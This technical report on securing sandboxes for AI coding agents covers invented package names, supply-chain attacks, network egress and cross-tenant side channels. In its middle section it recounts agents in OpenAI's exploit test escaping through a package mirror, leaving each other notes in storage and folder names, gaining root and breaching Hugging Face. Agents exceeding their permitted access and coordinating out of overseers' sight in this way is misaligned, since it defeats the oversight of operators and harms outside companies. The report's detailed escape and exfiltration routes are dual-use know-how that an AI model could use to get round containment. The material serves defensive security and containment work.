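*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the output and asked each model which packages it would need. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

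Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. These figures may be slightly low, because any invented name that an attacker had already registered counted as real. But only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from answers to a direct question. An agent that reads documentation before installing anything might invent fewer names.

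Many of the invented package names were predictable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can find the recurring names by running ordinary prompts, without access to the victim.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist. The only open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the same range as the commercial ones. Churilov took names from install commands and from the code itself, so the comparison with the earlier study is rough.

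Small models still invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python package names and 49.1% of its Rust package names.

It is less certain how often attackers register these names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

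Suppose 5% of an operator's installs name a nonexistent package, and attackers have registered one in 1,000 of those names. Each install then has a 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 chance of being hostile. In 10,000 installs, the operator should expect 0.5 hostile ones, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 39%. A service like Tencent's, with millions of sandboxes a day, would reach 10,000 installs daily even if only one sandbox in 100 installed anything.

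The assumed 5% is at the top of Churilov's range. If attackers held only one in 2,282 names, matching the single confirmed case of malware, the chance of at least one hostile install would be about 20%. If all 25 registrations were hostile, the chance would be over 99%. Attackers would also choose the names that models invent most often, which raises the risk. The calculation treats installs as independent, but the same invented name will tend to recur in a service that runs similar jobs, so the service might have no hostile installs for months and then hundreds in a day.

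### Which measures would have stopped these attacks?

Operators can pin an image by its digest, the hash of its contents. If anyone changes the image, the digest no longer matches. A tag such as `latest` is a label that the publisher or an attacker can move to a different image. Cornelißen reports that during the October attack, LiteLLM's tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to infected images, and continued to do so for almost an hour after the package was removed from PyPI.

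A lock file does the same for packages, including indirect dependencies, if it records a digest for each one. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which developers often use for this, records only names and versions. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was safe in March because it pinned its dependencies. Pinning Trivy to a known digest would have stopped that attack a step earlier. But pinning also preserves any malicious code already present, so an operator who pinned a Debian image with the xz backdoor would have kept the backdoor.

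A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, not that the file is safe. LiteLLM began signing its images after the March attack, but in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. In November, LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, which prevents key theft but probably would not have helped in October, when the attacker controlled the release process.

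Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for these records. In March, the attackers uploaded infected versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, so those versions could not have had a genuine record from the project's usual build system. An installer that required one would have rejected them, but LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for these records only after the attack.

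Neely (2026) reports in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the attacker pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository in October. If so, an accurate record would have named the lookalike repository, and an installer could have noticed. However, Neely relied on LiteLLM's first report, and the company later said parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete.

Provenance also cannot detect a malicious maintainer who uses the normal process. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 attacks on open-source projects and, according to Willison's summary, three involved a maintainer handing control to someone who proved untrustworthy. An independent rebuild can catch some of these cases. The xz release contained build code that was missing from the public repository, so comparing the release with a rebuild from that repository might have revealed the difference.

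A software inventory lists the packages and versions in an image. Operators can use it to identify which images to replace and which credentials to change, though it would not have stopped any of these attacks. For agents, the inventory also has to include packages installed during a run, because the evidence of them is otherwise lost when the sandbox is deleted.

A waiting period makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. Python's pip and uv and JavaScript's npm support this. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, which lasted only hours. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because the infected Debian images date from March 11, 2024, more than two weeks before the discovery. It also helps little against invented package names, since an attacker can register a name and let the package age.

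If everyone waited to install new releases, some malware might take longer to find. Snyk reports that one user discovered the March attack because a mistake in the malware made his computer run out of memory. But PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, so detection does not depend entirely on victims. Waiting also delays security fixes, so operators need an exception for those.

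An offline build uses only packages that the operator has already downloaded and checked. If the agent requests any other package, the installation fails, whether the package is real or invented. The table assumes that the operator was already enforcing each measure before the attack.

| Measure | xz images | Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
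| Digest pins and lock files | Only if made before the infection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent cannot add packages |
| Signatures | No | Only if the attacker lacked the signing key | Only if the attacker lacked the signing key | No | No |
| Build provenance | Perhaps, with an independent rebuild | Probably, if required | Yes, if required | Perhaps, if it named the wrong repository | No |
| Software inventory | No, but helps cleanup | No, but helps cleanup | No, but helps cleanup | No, but helps cleanup | No, but helps cleanup |
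| Three-day wait | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Offline build | Only if the stored packages were clean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Offline builds and strict lock files are the best protection against hostile packages, but they restrict the agent most. A coding agent that repairs an unfamiliar project may need a package that nobody has checked, and someone then has to approve it or let the agent fetch it. Whatever the operator chooses, a hostile package can steal only what the sandbox contains or can reach. A thief can do much less with a token that expires within an hour and works for one repository than with a developer's permanent credentials.

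## Can a sandbox that installs packages be cut off from the internet?

An agent that installs packages as it works needs a connection to a package source. Operators limit that connection through egress control, which restricts network traffic leaving the sandbox. They can block all outgoing traffic, allow only listed destinations, or direct package requests to a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies.

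A sandbox with stronger isolation still needs network restrictions, because code can steal data without escaping. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that code can also scan internal networks, even from inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes with a network filter, but the argument applies to other companies' sandboxes too.

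### Blocking all traffic, or most of it

Blocking all traffic is the most reliable choice, and it works with package installation if the operator knows in advance which packages the job needs. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes sandboxes that start with full internet access, install their packages and then lose all access without a restart. Unless the code escapes the sandbox, data can then leave only in the job's output or through hardware that the sandbox shares with others.

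A hostile package can run code during installation and keep running afterwards, so an operator with private data should cut off access to the registry before letting the data in. Vercel's example installs packages, downloads a dataset and then closes the network. That order is safe only if the data is public or every package is trustworthy.

This approach does not suit an agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package. The operator can instead leave the network on and allow only listed destinations, but such an allowlist may let through more than it seems to. For example, data can leak through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. A lookup can travel to a server that the name's owner controls, so code in the sandbox can send data out by putting it in the name. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) showed that Amazon's AgentCore sandbox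 could leak data through DNS in a mode meant to isolate it from the network.

Software can also misapply the list. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime tool did not properly enforce its network restrictions when the list was empty, so the strictest setting could leave the network open. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a fix in version 0.0.16.

Even a correctly applied list of approved hostnames is coarse, because one hostname can serve many customers. Vercel acknowledges that its filter controls which hostname a connection requests, and that a different application behind that hostname may handle the request. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports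 that Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a fix.

Some providers also keep credentials out of the sandbox. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) offer a proxy that adds the credentials to approved requests after they leave the sandbox. Code in the sandbox can still use the credentials for whatever the proxy permits, but it cannot copy them and use them elsewhere.

The operator then has to trust the software that handles the keys. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Docker had fixed a flaw in its sandbox product. The flaw could let a malicious update to a third-party agent kit that the developer had already approved redirect API keys to an attacker's server.

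### Why a mirror has to be trusted

A sandbox that installs packages through a mirror can still have a path to the internet, even though it never contacts a public registry directly. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand needs its own internet connection, and it acts on requests from untrusted code. If a flaw lets one of those requests direct the mirror to another address, the sandbox has internet access no matter how strict its own firewall is.

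The mirror's code, configuration and administrator accounts therefore belong to the trusted computing base, and so does every other service the sandbox can reach. The mirror also supplies code to many sandboxes, so anyone who controls it may be able to change what those sandboxes run.

Sandboxes that can write to the same service can communicate through it, using the kind of storage channel Lampson described in 1973. A shared credential makes this easier and makes it harder to tell from the service's records which sandbox did what.

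Communication between agents matters because separate sandboxes should prevent one agent's discovery from helping the others. Suppose 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out. There is then a 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, chance that at least one succeeds, and on average 1.2 agents get out. If the agents can leave each other notes, all 1,200 may get out after a single success.

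### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved shared channel between July 7 and 13.

The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

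OpenAI's technical report describes an environment that gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network separately. Containers were meant to get packages from internal mirrors, including one that ran the commercial program JFrog Artifactory. Many workloads shared a credential for the Artifactory mirror. Some workloads could also view internet content through a service called WebCache.

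The agents sought internet access to find the test's solutions online. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared channel. Similarly, during training in May, an agent without internet access tried to get out through the mirror after it received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. An operator who blocks the network should therefore check that the task can be done offline, because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to probe every service it can still reach.

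The table shows when the main boundaries failed.

| Date in 2026 | Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Mirror | Agents reached the internet through it |
| June 26 | Mirror | Agents gained administrator rights |
| July 8 | Rebuilt mirror | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 9 | The sandbox's parent virtual machine | Two agents separately gained root |
| July 13 | Rebuilt mirror | Agents gained administrator rights again |
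| July 19 | Host of a mirror container | Agents gained root through a kernel flaw |

On July 9, one of the agents with root in the virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror. Blocking direct traffic was not enough because the sandbox could still connect to the mirror, which was vulnerable and had its own internet connection.

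Agents also used the mirror to leave notes for each other. At first they put the notes in files, using the credential OpenAI had given them without exploiting a software flaw. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads, rebuilt the mirror and restricted the requests it accepted. By July 8, agents were leaving notes in folder names instead.

Agents also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. A host that requested the image by its digest would have rejected the substitute.

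Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, they used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production dataset workers. They gained root on at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), JFrog has since released a version of Artifactory whose release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

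### Why detection took so long

OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, more than 11 days after agents had regained internet access. An internal team had already noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the mirror to communicate and move through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

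Heavy use by agents knocked the mirror offline, and on July 5 responders found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again within about a day.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

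### Fifteen days with a public kernel flaw

On July 19, agents were already running code in a container that hosted the mirror, and they used a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain root on the machine underneath. OpenAI treats this event as separate from the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened later and did not contribute to it.

The root cause was a size calculation error in the kernel's code for sending IPv6 traffic. When the kernel carried leftover data from one packet into the next, it could set aside too little memory and write past the end of the buffer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) shows that the flaw became public on July 4, 15 days before the agents used it. The agents could adapt a published exploit instead of finding the flaw themselves.

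UW–Madison's July 23 *Cybersecurity Announcement* says patches were available for most affected distributions. OpenAI does not name the distribution its host used, so the patch may have been available for less than the full 15 days. Operators who could not patch or restart immediately could temporarily turn off user namespaces.

The same announcement says that nobody had reported attacks using the flaw, although OpenAI's agents had used it four days earlier. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27, which was 54 days after the flaw became public. An operator who waits for that listing before treating a patch as urgent could leave a host exposed for almost eight weeks.

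On July 19, agents went beyond one machine and gained administrator rights over a connected Kubernetes cluster. They also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Which failures does the redesign address?

OpenAI's immediate response was to block all outbound traffic from the research containers, require a microVM for every workload and remove Artifactory from the environment. Its longer-term plan covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. To isolate high-risk model code, the plan uses three controls:

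- High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two independent layers restrict that sandbox's network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

Virtual machines make it harder for code to take over the machine it runs on, but they would not have stopped agents from sending requests to the mirror, which is how the agents reached the internet. The two network layers protect against a mistake or a break-in at either one, but give little protection if both allow traffic to the same vulnerable service. The work on supporting services is therefore the most relevant to what happened to Hugging Face.

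| Failure | Change | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror gave sandboxes a route to the internet | Artifactory removed; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk code | A flaw in a replacement service |
| Sandboxes shared a credential and writable storage | Shared credential removed; services isolated or replaced | Any service that still stores what sandboxes send |
| Agents gained root in the parent virtual machine | Virtual-machine sandboxes and a separate network layer in the cluster | Flaws in the virtual machine software |
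| A mirror host had a known kernel flaw | Automated security testing and faster repairs | Slow patching of hosts outside the sandboxes |
| Staff let the test continue after an alert | New rules for pausing tests | Activity that raises no alert |

High-risk code may still use a cached internet service where a workflow needs one. This requires care because in May agents used WebCache to create repositories on Hugging Face. A service that only returns pages it has already stored is much safer than one that forwards new requests. OpenAI says it will allow live fetching for other workloads only case by case.

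The new rules for pausing tests apply to alerts from automated monitoring of the models' reasoning. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, since responders had one on June 27 and let the test continue. The pause rule would have made more difference that day, because they already knew the activity was real.

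Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". The criticism is fair if an operator can install everything before a test begins. If an agent needs packages on demand, a read-only package store with no internet connection could supply them without giving the agent a route out of the sandbox or a place to leave messages.

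## What can leak between containers without an escape?

Code that stays inside its container and has no network access can still get information about other containers on the same host. The containers share a kernel, a page cache and a processor, and one container's activity affects how these behave for the others.

In a side channel, a program leaks information unintentionally. For example, it may use the processor's cache differently depending on its secret key, and a program in another container that observes the cache may work out the key. In a covert channel, one program deliberately creates a pattern for another to read. Covert channels usually carry more data, because the sender can use a clear signal and repeat it. An attacker who can read a secret in a sandbox without a network connection can use a covert channel to pass it to a program they control on the same host that has a connection.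 OpenAI's agents did not need such a channel in July 2026, because they could leave messages in the package mirror's storage.

### What the kernel shows every container

A container can read information about its host from files under `/proc` and `/sys`, where Linux describes the state of the machine. *ContainerLeaks* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2017) compared the contents of these files inside a container and on the host. If they matched, the container could see data about the whole machine. The paper lists 21 files and groups of files that leaked in this way, including some that report memory use, processor activity, temperature and power consumption. They leaked because some kernel code did not check which namespace a request came from, and some parts of the kernel had no namespace at all. Most of these files were also readable in five commercial container clouds when the researchers last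 checked, in November 2016.

An attacker can use the files to find out which containers share a host, even though they contain no passwords. One file holds a random identifier that the kernel generates when it starts, so two containers that read the same value must be using the same kernel. In one of the clouds, the researchers used a similar file to check where their containers were running. They kept starting new ones and deleting those on other machines until three were on the same server, which took "trivial effort".

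They also used the host's energy counter to time an attack on a data center's power supply. Data centers often install more servers than their power supply could run at full load, so a large enough spike can trip a circuit breaker. The researchers waited until other customers' workloads were using a lot of power, then pushed eight servers to 1,359 watts in two attempts. Attacking every five minutes instead reached only 1,280 watts in nine attempts.

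Operators can hide the files, as runc does for some of them, but this may break programs that read them. Adding the missing namespace checks to the kernel is more thorough but takes much longer, because developers have to fix each file's code separately. gVisor and virtual machines avoid most of these leaks because their own kernels supply the files. The 2016 results are too old to describe today's clouds, but an operator can run the same comparison on current hosts.

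### Watching the page cache

Copy Fail let a process change shared pages in the page cache. A side channel only has to reveal whether a page is in the cache. Gruss, Kraft and colleagues showed in *Page Cache Attacks* (2019) that an unprivileged program could use this information to monitor which parts of files other programs were using. The observer forces a page out of the cache, waits, and checks whether it has returned. If it has, another program has probably used that part of the file.

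This also works between containers that share image layers. In an example from Boskov's *Cross container Linux page cache attacks*, an observer in one container can tell when another runs the same database program. The observer learns which 4-kilobyte pages the other container has used, but not what data it processed.

The 2019 attack was slow on Linux, at no more than 6.7 measurements per second. Linux already had a patch when Meissner (2019) announced the attack to a security mailing list in *New pagecache based sidechannel attack published*. But version 6.5 of the kernel introduced `cachestat`, a system call that reports on cached pages. *Reviving and Advancing Page Cache Attacks on Linux*, a post by one of the researchers who studied it, explains that the call revealed this information even for other users' files, as long as everyone may read them.

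*Eviction Notice* describes newer attacks that make more than a million measurements per second. They can detect when someone starts a shell in a neighboring container and measure the time between keystrokes. Two cooperating programs could use the page cache to send 37.7 kilobytes per second with almost no errors.

Giving each tenant a separate copy of the image stops this kind of monitoring between tenants, but it uses more memory. If 100 tenants each use the same 500 megabytes of files, separate copies take 50 gigabytes instead of half a gigabyte.

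### Cache timing between two tenants

The processor has its own caches, which hold recently used data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory, and a program can measure the difference.

Suppose tenant A runs a web service that signs messages with a secret key, and tenant B runs an untrusted script on the same processor. A's cryptography library processes the key one bit at a time and performs an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The two containers share an image layer, so the host keeps one copy of the library in memory for both.

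B removes the multiplication code from the processor's cache, waits briefly and then measures how long it takes to read that code. A fast read means that A has just used the code, so the bit was probably 1, while a slow read suggests a 0. B reads only a library that it is allowed to read, so no permission check can prevent the leak.

Without a shared copy, B can fill part of the cache with its own data and check later whether that data has become slow to read, which would mean something else has displaced it. This method is less precise because unrelated activity can also displace the data. Separate image copies therefore make cache timing harder but do not prevent it.

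Carefully written cryptography libraries perform the same operations and memory accesses whatever the key is. This protects the key but not other data, such as a customer's search terms in a database whose memory accesses depend on them. The developers of seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, are working on a more general defense called time protection.

Shared hardware other than caches can also leak information. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a study that used changes in processor frequency to identify what was running in Docker, gVisor and Firecracker, Amazon's program for running microVMs.

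### Traces of discarded instructions

The leak in the example above requires A's library to behave differently depending on its key. Transient execution can expose data even when the victim's program has no such weakness.

Processors save time by guessing the outcome of a decision in a program, such as whether a number is within a permitted range, and starting to run the instructions that would follow. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. If the discarded instructions used a secret to choose what to load, an attacker can time memory accesses to find out what they loaded and so recover the secret.

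Researchers found several ways to exploit this in 2018:

- **Meltdown** let a program briefly use data from kernel memory before the processor finished checking whether it had permission. Operating systems responded by removing most kernel memory from the address maps that ordinary programs use.
- **Spectre** makes another program's own code leak. The attacker influences the processor's guesses so that the victim briefly runs instructions it would normally skip.
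- **L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF)** affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. When a program's address map marks a page as absent, the processor should stop. Affected processors still briefly supply data from the first-level (L1) cache if the address matches.

A related group of flaws, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), leaks data from small buffers inside a processor core. Updates to the kernel and microcode (the processor's internal code) clear these buffers when the processor switches to an untrusted program.

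Spectre has been harder to fix than Meltdown because guessing is basic to the design of fast processors. Randal concludes in *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware* that the only reliable countermeasure is to stop processors from working ahead on guesses. This would give up much of the speed that guessing provides, so manufacturers and kernel developers have mostly blocked particular attacks instead.

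### Does a separate kernel help?

A virtual machine also has its own page cache, so it avoids most of the operating-system leaks, but it still shares the processor. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues ran known demonstrations of transient execution attacks on an Intel Skylake server, both in ordinary processes and in Firecracker microVMs. They found that Firecracker itself added almost no protection.

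One MDS attack worked only between microVMs and leaked nothing between ordinary processes on the same server, even with all kernel defenses off. The researchers think the difference comes from how virtual machines translate memory addresses. The kernel's MDS defense stopped the leak, but Amazon's setup guide for Firecracker did not mention this defense. Most Linux distributions turn it on by default, so many operators would have had it anyway.

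Amazon's guide recommended disabling simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets each processor core run two threads at once, but this did not stop this MDS attack. Some Spectre attacks also still worked when the two microVMs took turns on one core. One Spectre attack that stopped working had probably succeeded before because a Linux bug had switched off a defense.

These tests show that leaks are possible, but not that a stranger could easily steal a customer's key. The researchers used victim programs written for the demonstrations, and for the Spectre tests between microVMs they turned off the random placement of code in memory. Amazon told them that additional protections kept its own services safe. It agreed that Firecracker's protection against these leaks depends on the processor's microcode and on secure host and guest systems, and planned to update its guide.

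VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, attacks QEMU, the host program that runs a virtual machine. Code in the virtual machine influences the processor's branch predictions so that QEMU briefly loads secrets from its own memory when it next runs. Linux already cleared this influence when it switched between processes, but QEMU can resume directly after its virtual machine without such a switch.

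SC Media reports that the VMScape attack leaks 32 bytes per second, with 98.7% accuracy and a 43% success rate. It could read a disk-encryption key within 128 seconds. The whole attack, including the search for the key, took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*.

Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists the affected processors as all AMD Zen generations so far, related processors from the Chinese company Hygon, and several Intel generations, including Cascade Lake and many chips from Alder Lake onward. News reports mostly named Zen and Intel's Coffee Lake. Linux now clears the processor's record of past decisions after a potentially malicious virtual machine runs and before QEMU resumes. It skips this step when QEMU does not need to run, which limits the slowdown. Hosts with SMT may need a further setting for full protection. According to Intel's *More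 Information on VMSCAPE* (2025), Linux could fix the problem with existing defenses.

### L1TF Reloaded

The most realistic of these attacks combines two flaws that cloud providers thought they had under control. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used it to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud.

A virtual machine controls its own address map, so it can use L1TF to try to read data at any physical address on the host. This works only if its core's L1 cache holds the data. Providers therefore clear this cache before a virtual machine runs. They also use core scheduling, which prevents tenants who do not trust each other from using the two threads of a core at the same time.

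The researchers got around both defenses by making the host load the victim's data. They found a request to KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines, that uses a number from the guest to look up an entry in a list. KVM checks that the number is in range, but the processor can predict that the check will pass and load data from far outside the list into the cache. Developers had considered such code fairly harmless because loading the data does not reveal it by itself. The attacker's virtual machine, running on the core's other thread, then used L1TF to read the data. Core scheduling helped the attack by placing both of the attacker's virtual processors on the same core.

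The attack read about one byte per second. On Google's cloud only about half of the bytes were correct, so the researchers added checks and retries. The private key consisted of two large prime numbers. A misread number is almost never prime, so the researchers could check whether they had read the key correctly by testing whether the numbers were prime.

The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs on mostly idle machines and took 14.2 hours on average. Reading the key took about 24 minutes. The rest of the time was spent locating the data, mainly searching for a starting address in the host's memory. That search took between half an hour and three days. When the researchers added virtual machines that put heavy load on the cache, disk and network, all ten runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

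On Amazon's cloud, the attack read data from the host but not from other virtual machines. Amazon removes customers' memory from the host kernel's address map, so the kernel cannot load it by mistake. Google introduced a similar protection after the researchers reported the attack in May 2025, and paid them more than $150,000. Linux developers also fixed the code the attack used. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020, but the researchers found this example within a few hours of reading.

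### How much can an attacker read?

At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes 2.56 seconds to leak, and an hour yields 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes. The table compares this with the measured rates. The comparison doesn't allow for errors or the time needed to find the data.

| Channel | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Data in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 45 kilobytes |
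| L1TF Reloaded | About 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | 3.6 kilobytes |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 115 kilobytes |
| Page cache, between cooperating programs | 37.7 kilobytes per second | Under 1 millisecond | 136 megabytes |

Noise slows an attacker but may not stop the attack. Suppose each reading of a bit has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of reading all 256 bits correctly in one pass is 0.9²⁵⁶, or practically zero. But if the victim uses the key repeatedly, the attacker can read each bit nine times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, each bit then has about a 0.09% chance of being wrong, and the attacker has about an 80% chance of recovering the whole key in 23 seconds.

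Two cooperating programs can do better by adding an error-correcting code. With an error rate of p, the theoretical limit is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) correct bits for each bit sent. For p = 0.1 this is 0.53, so the channel that sends 100 bits per second could carry up to 53 correct bits per second.

Slow channels mainly threaten small secrets such as keys and passwords. At 100 bits per second, a 50-megabyte code repository would take more than 46 days to copy. The page-cache channel could copy it in about 22 minutes, but only with a cooperating program that can already read the repository.

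### What the defenses cost

No single setting closes all of these channels.

| Defense | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding host files | Leaks through `/proc` and `/sys` | Page-cache and hardware leaks | Some monitoring tools stop working |
| Separate image copies | Page-cache monitoring and the most precise cache timing between tenants | Less precise cache timing, transient execution | Memory and disk space |
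| Kernel and microcode updates | Known attacks | New attacks and new combinations | Depends on the processor and workload |
| Core scheduling | Leaks between tenants on a core's two threads | Leaks between tenants who take turns | Some threads sit idle |
| Disabling SMT | Leaks between a core's two threads | Leaks between programs that take turns | Up to 30% of computing power |
| Keeping tenants' memory out of the host's address map | Attacks that make the host load that memory | The host's own data | Low, but hard to make complete |
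| Dedicated machines | Hardware leaks between tenants | Leaks between one tenant's own sandboxes, or from the host | Unused capacity |

Weissman and colleagues cite 30% as an upper estimate of the performance lost by disabling SMT. At that rate, an operator with 100 fully used servers would need about 143 to do the same work. Amazon accepts some loss of this kind on Lambda, its service for running short pieces of customers' code.

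Some defenses work only in combination. According to Hertogh and colleagues, clearing the L1 cache whenever a virtual machine resumes does not protect tenants from each other if they can use the two threads of a core at once (SMT). Adding core scheduling stops tenants from reading each other's data directly but leaves the host's data exposed. Disabling SMT also protects the host's data from L1TF, provided the host clears the cache on every resume. By default, Linux may skip this step when it considers the host code that just ran to be safe.

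Dedicated machines are easier to reason about, because isolation between tenants does not depend on knowing every processor flaw. The cost depends on how much of a machine each tenant uses. A host with 96 virtual processors can run 48 sandboxes with two processors each. If a tenant needs only 12 sandboxes at a time, three-quarters of the host sits idle. Large tenants may fill a machine easily. A service with thousands of small tenants could reserve dedicated machines for those with the most sensitive data.

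### How practical are these attacks?

L1TF Reloaded is the strongest evidence that one paying customer could steal secrets from another. The researchers rented ordinary virtual machines from two cloud providers, received no inside information and succeeded under heavy load. To protect real customers, they used physical machines that hosted only their own virtual machines, but both providers confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software. The *Rain report* by VUSec, the university group behind the attack, concludes that the attack put customer data on Google's cloud at direct risk.

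The attack also needed an older Intel processor, a victim on the same host, expert knowledge and many hours. Affected processors were still common in 2025. Four of Amazon's ten general-purpose Intel machine types and four of Google's 20 might have used them. The number of affected machines is unknown, because neither company publishes how many of each type it runs.

Before this work, Hertogh and colleagues knew of no reports of realistic attacks on commercial clouds. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that there had been no attacks, since these attacks leave few traces. Neither Google's monitoring nor Amazon's detected the team's months of experiments. Most criminals probably don't attempt these attacks because using a malicious package or an exposed password is much easier. AI could change this by reducing the expert effort required. OpenAI's system has already searched millions of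 lines of kernel code for other flaws, and looking for code that helps an attack like L1TF Reloaded is a similar task.

Processor flaws are a greater threat to cloud providers than to ordinary computer users. In SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*, researchers describe the providers' business as "remote code execution as a service" on shared hardware. A company that runs agents' code for many customers is in the same position.

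Keeping sandboxes short-lived gives some protection. In L1TF Reloaded, the search for a starting address has to begin again in each new virtual machine, and the later steps took more than three hours on average. A one-hour limit on each sandbox would have stopped a typical run, but not necessarily a faster attack such as VMScape. Code in an ordinary container also cannot edit its own address map, as the attackers' virtual machine did, because the host kernel controls that map. Containers are still not safer overall, since they expose far more of the host kernel than virtual machines do.

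An operator can reasonably give hardware leaks a low priority if the host holds no valuable secrets and its sandboxes may safely share information. *AI Code Sandboxes* excludes these leaks because it considers an operator who runs only its own workloads and worries about malicious code from a model. Excluding them is not reasonable for a company that rents a whole machine but runs code for several customers on it, or for a test in which agents in separate sandboxes must not communicate.

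## How do microVMs isolate code, and have they held?

A microVM gives each sandbox its own kernel, separate from the host's. Code that takes over the sandbox's kernel controls one virtual machine, called the guest, and still has to find a way through to the host. Dirty COW and Copy Fail were dangerous in containers because containers share the host's kernel, so hostile code was attacking the same kernel that protected everyone else.

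### A file write inside a virtual machine

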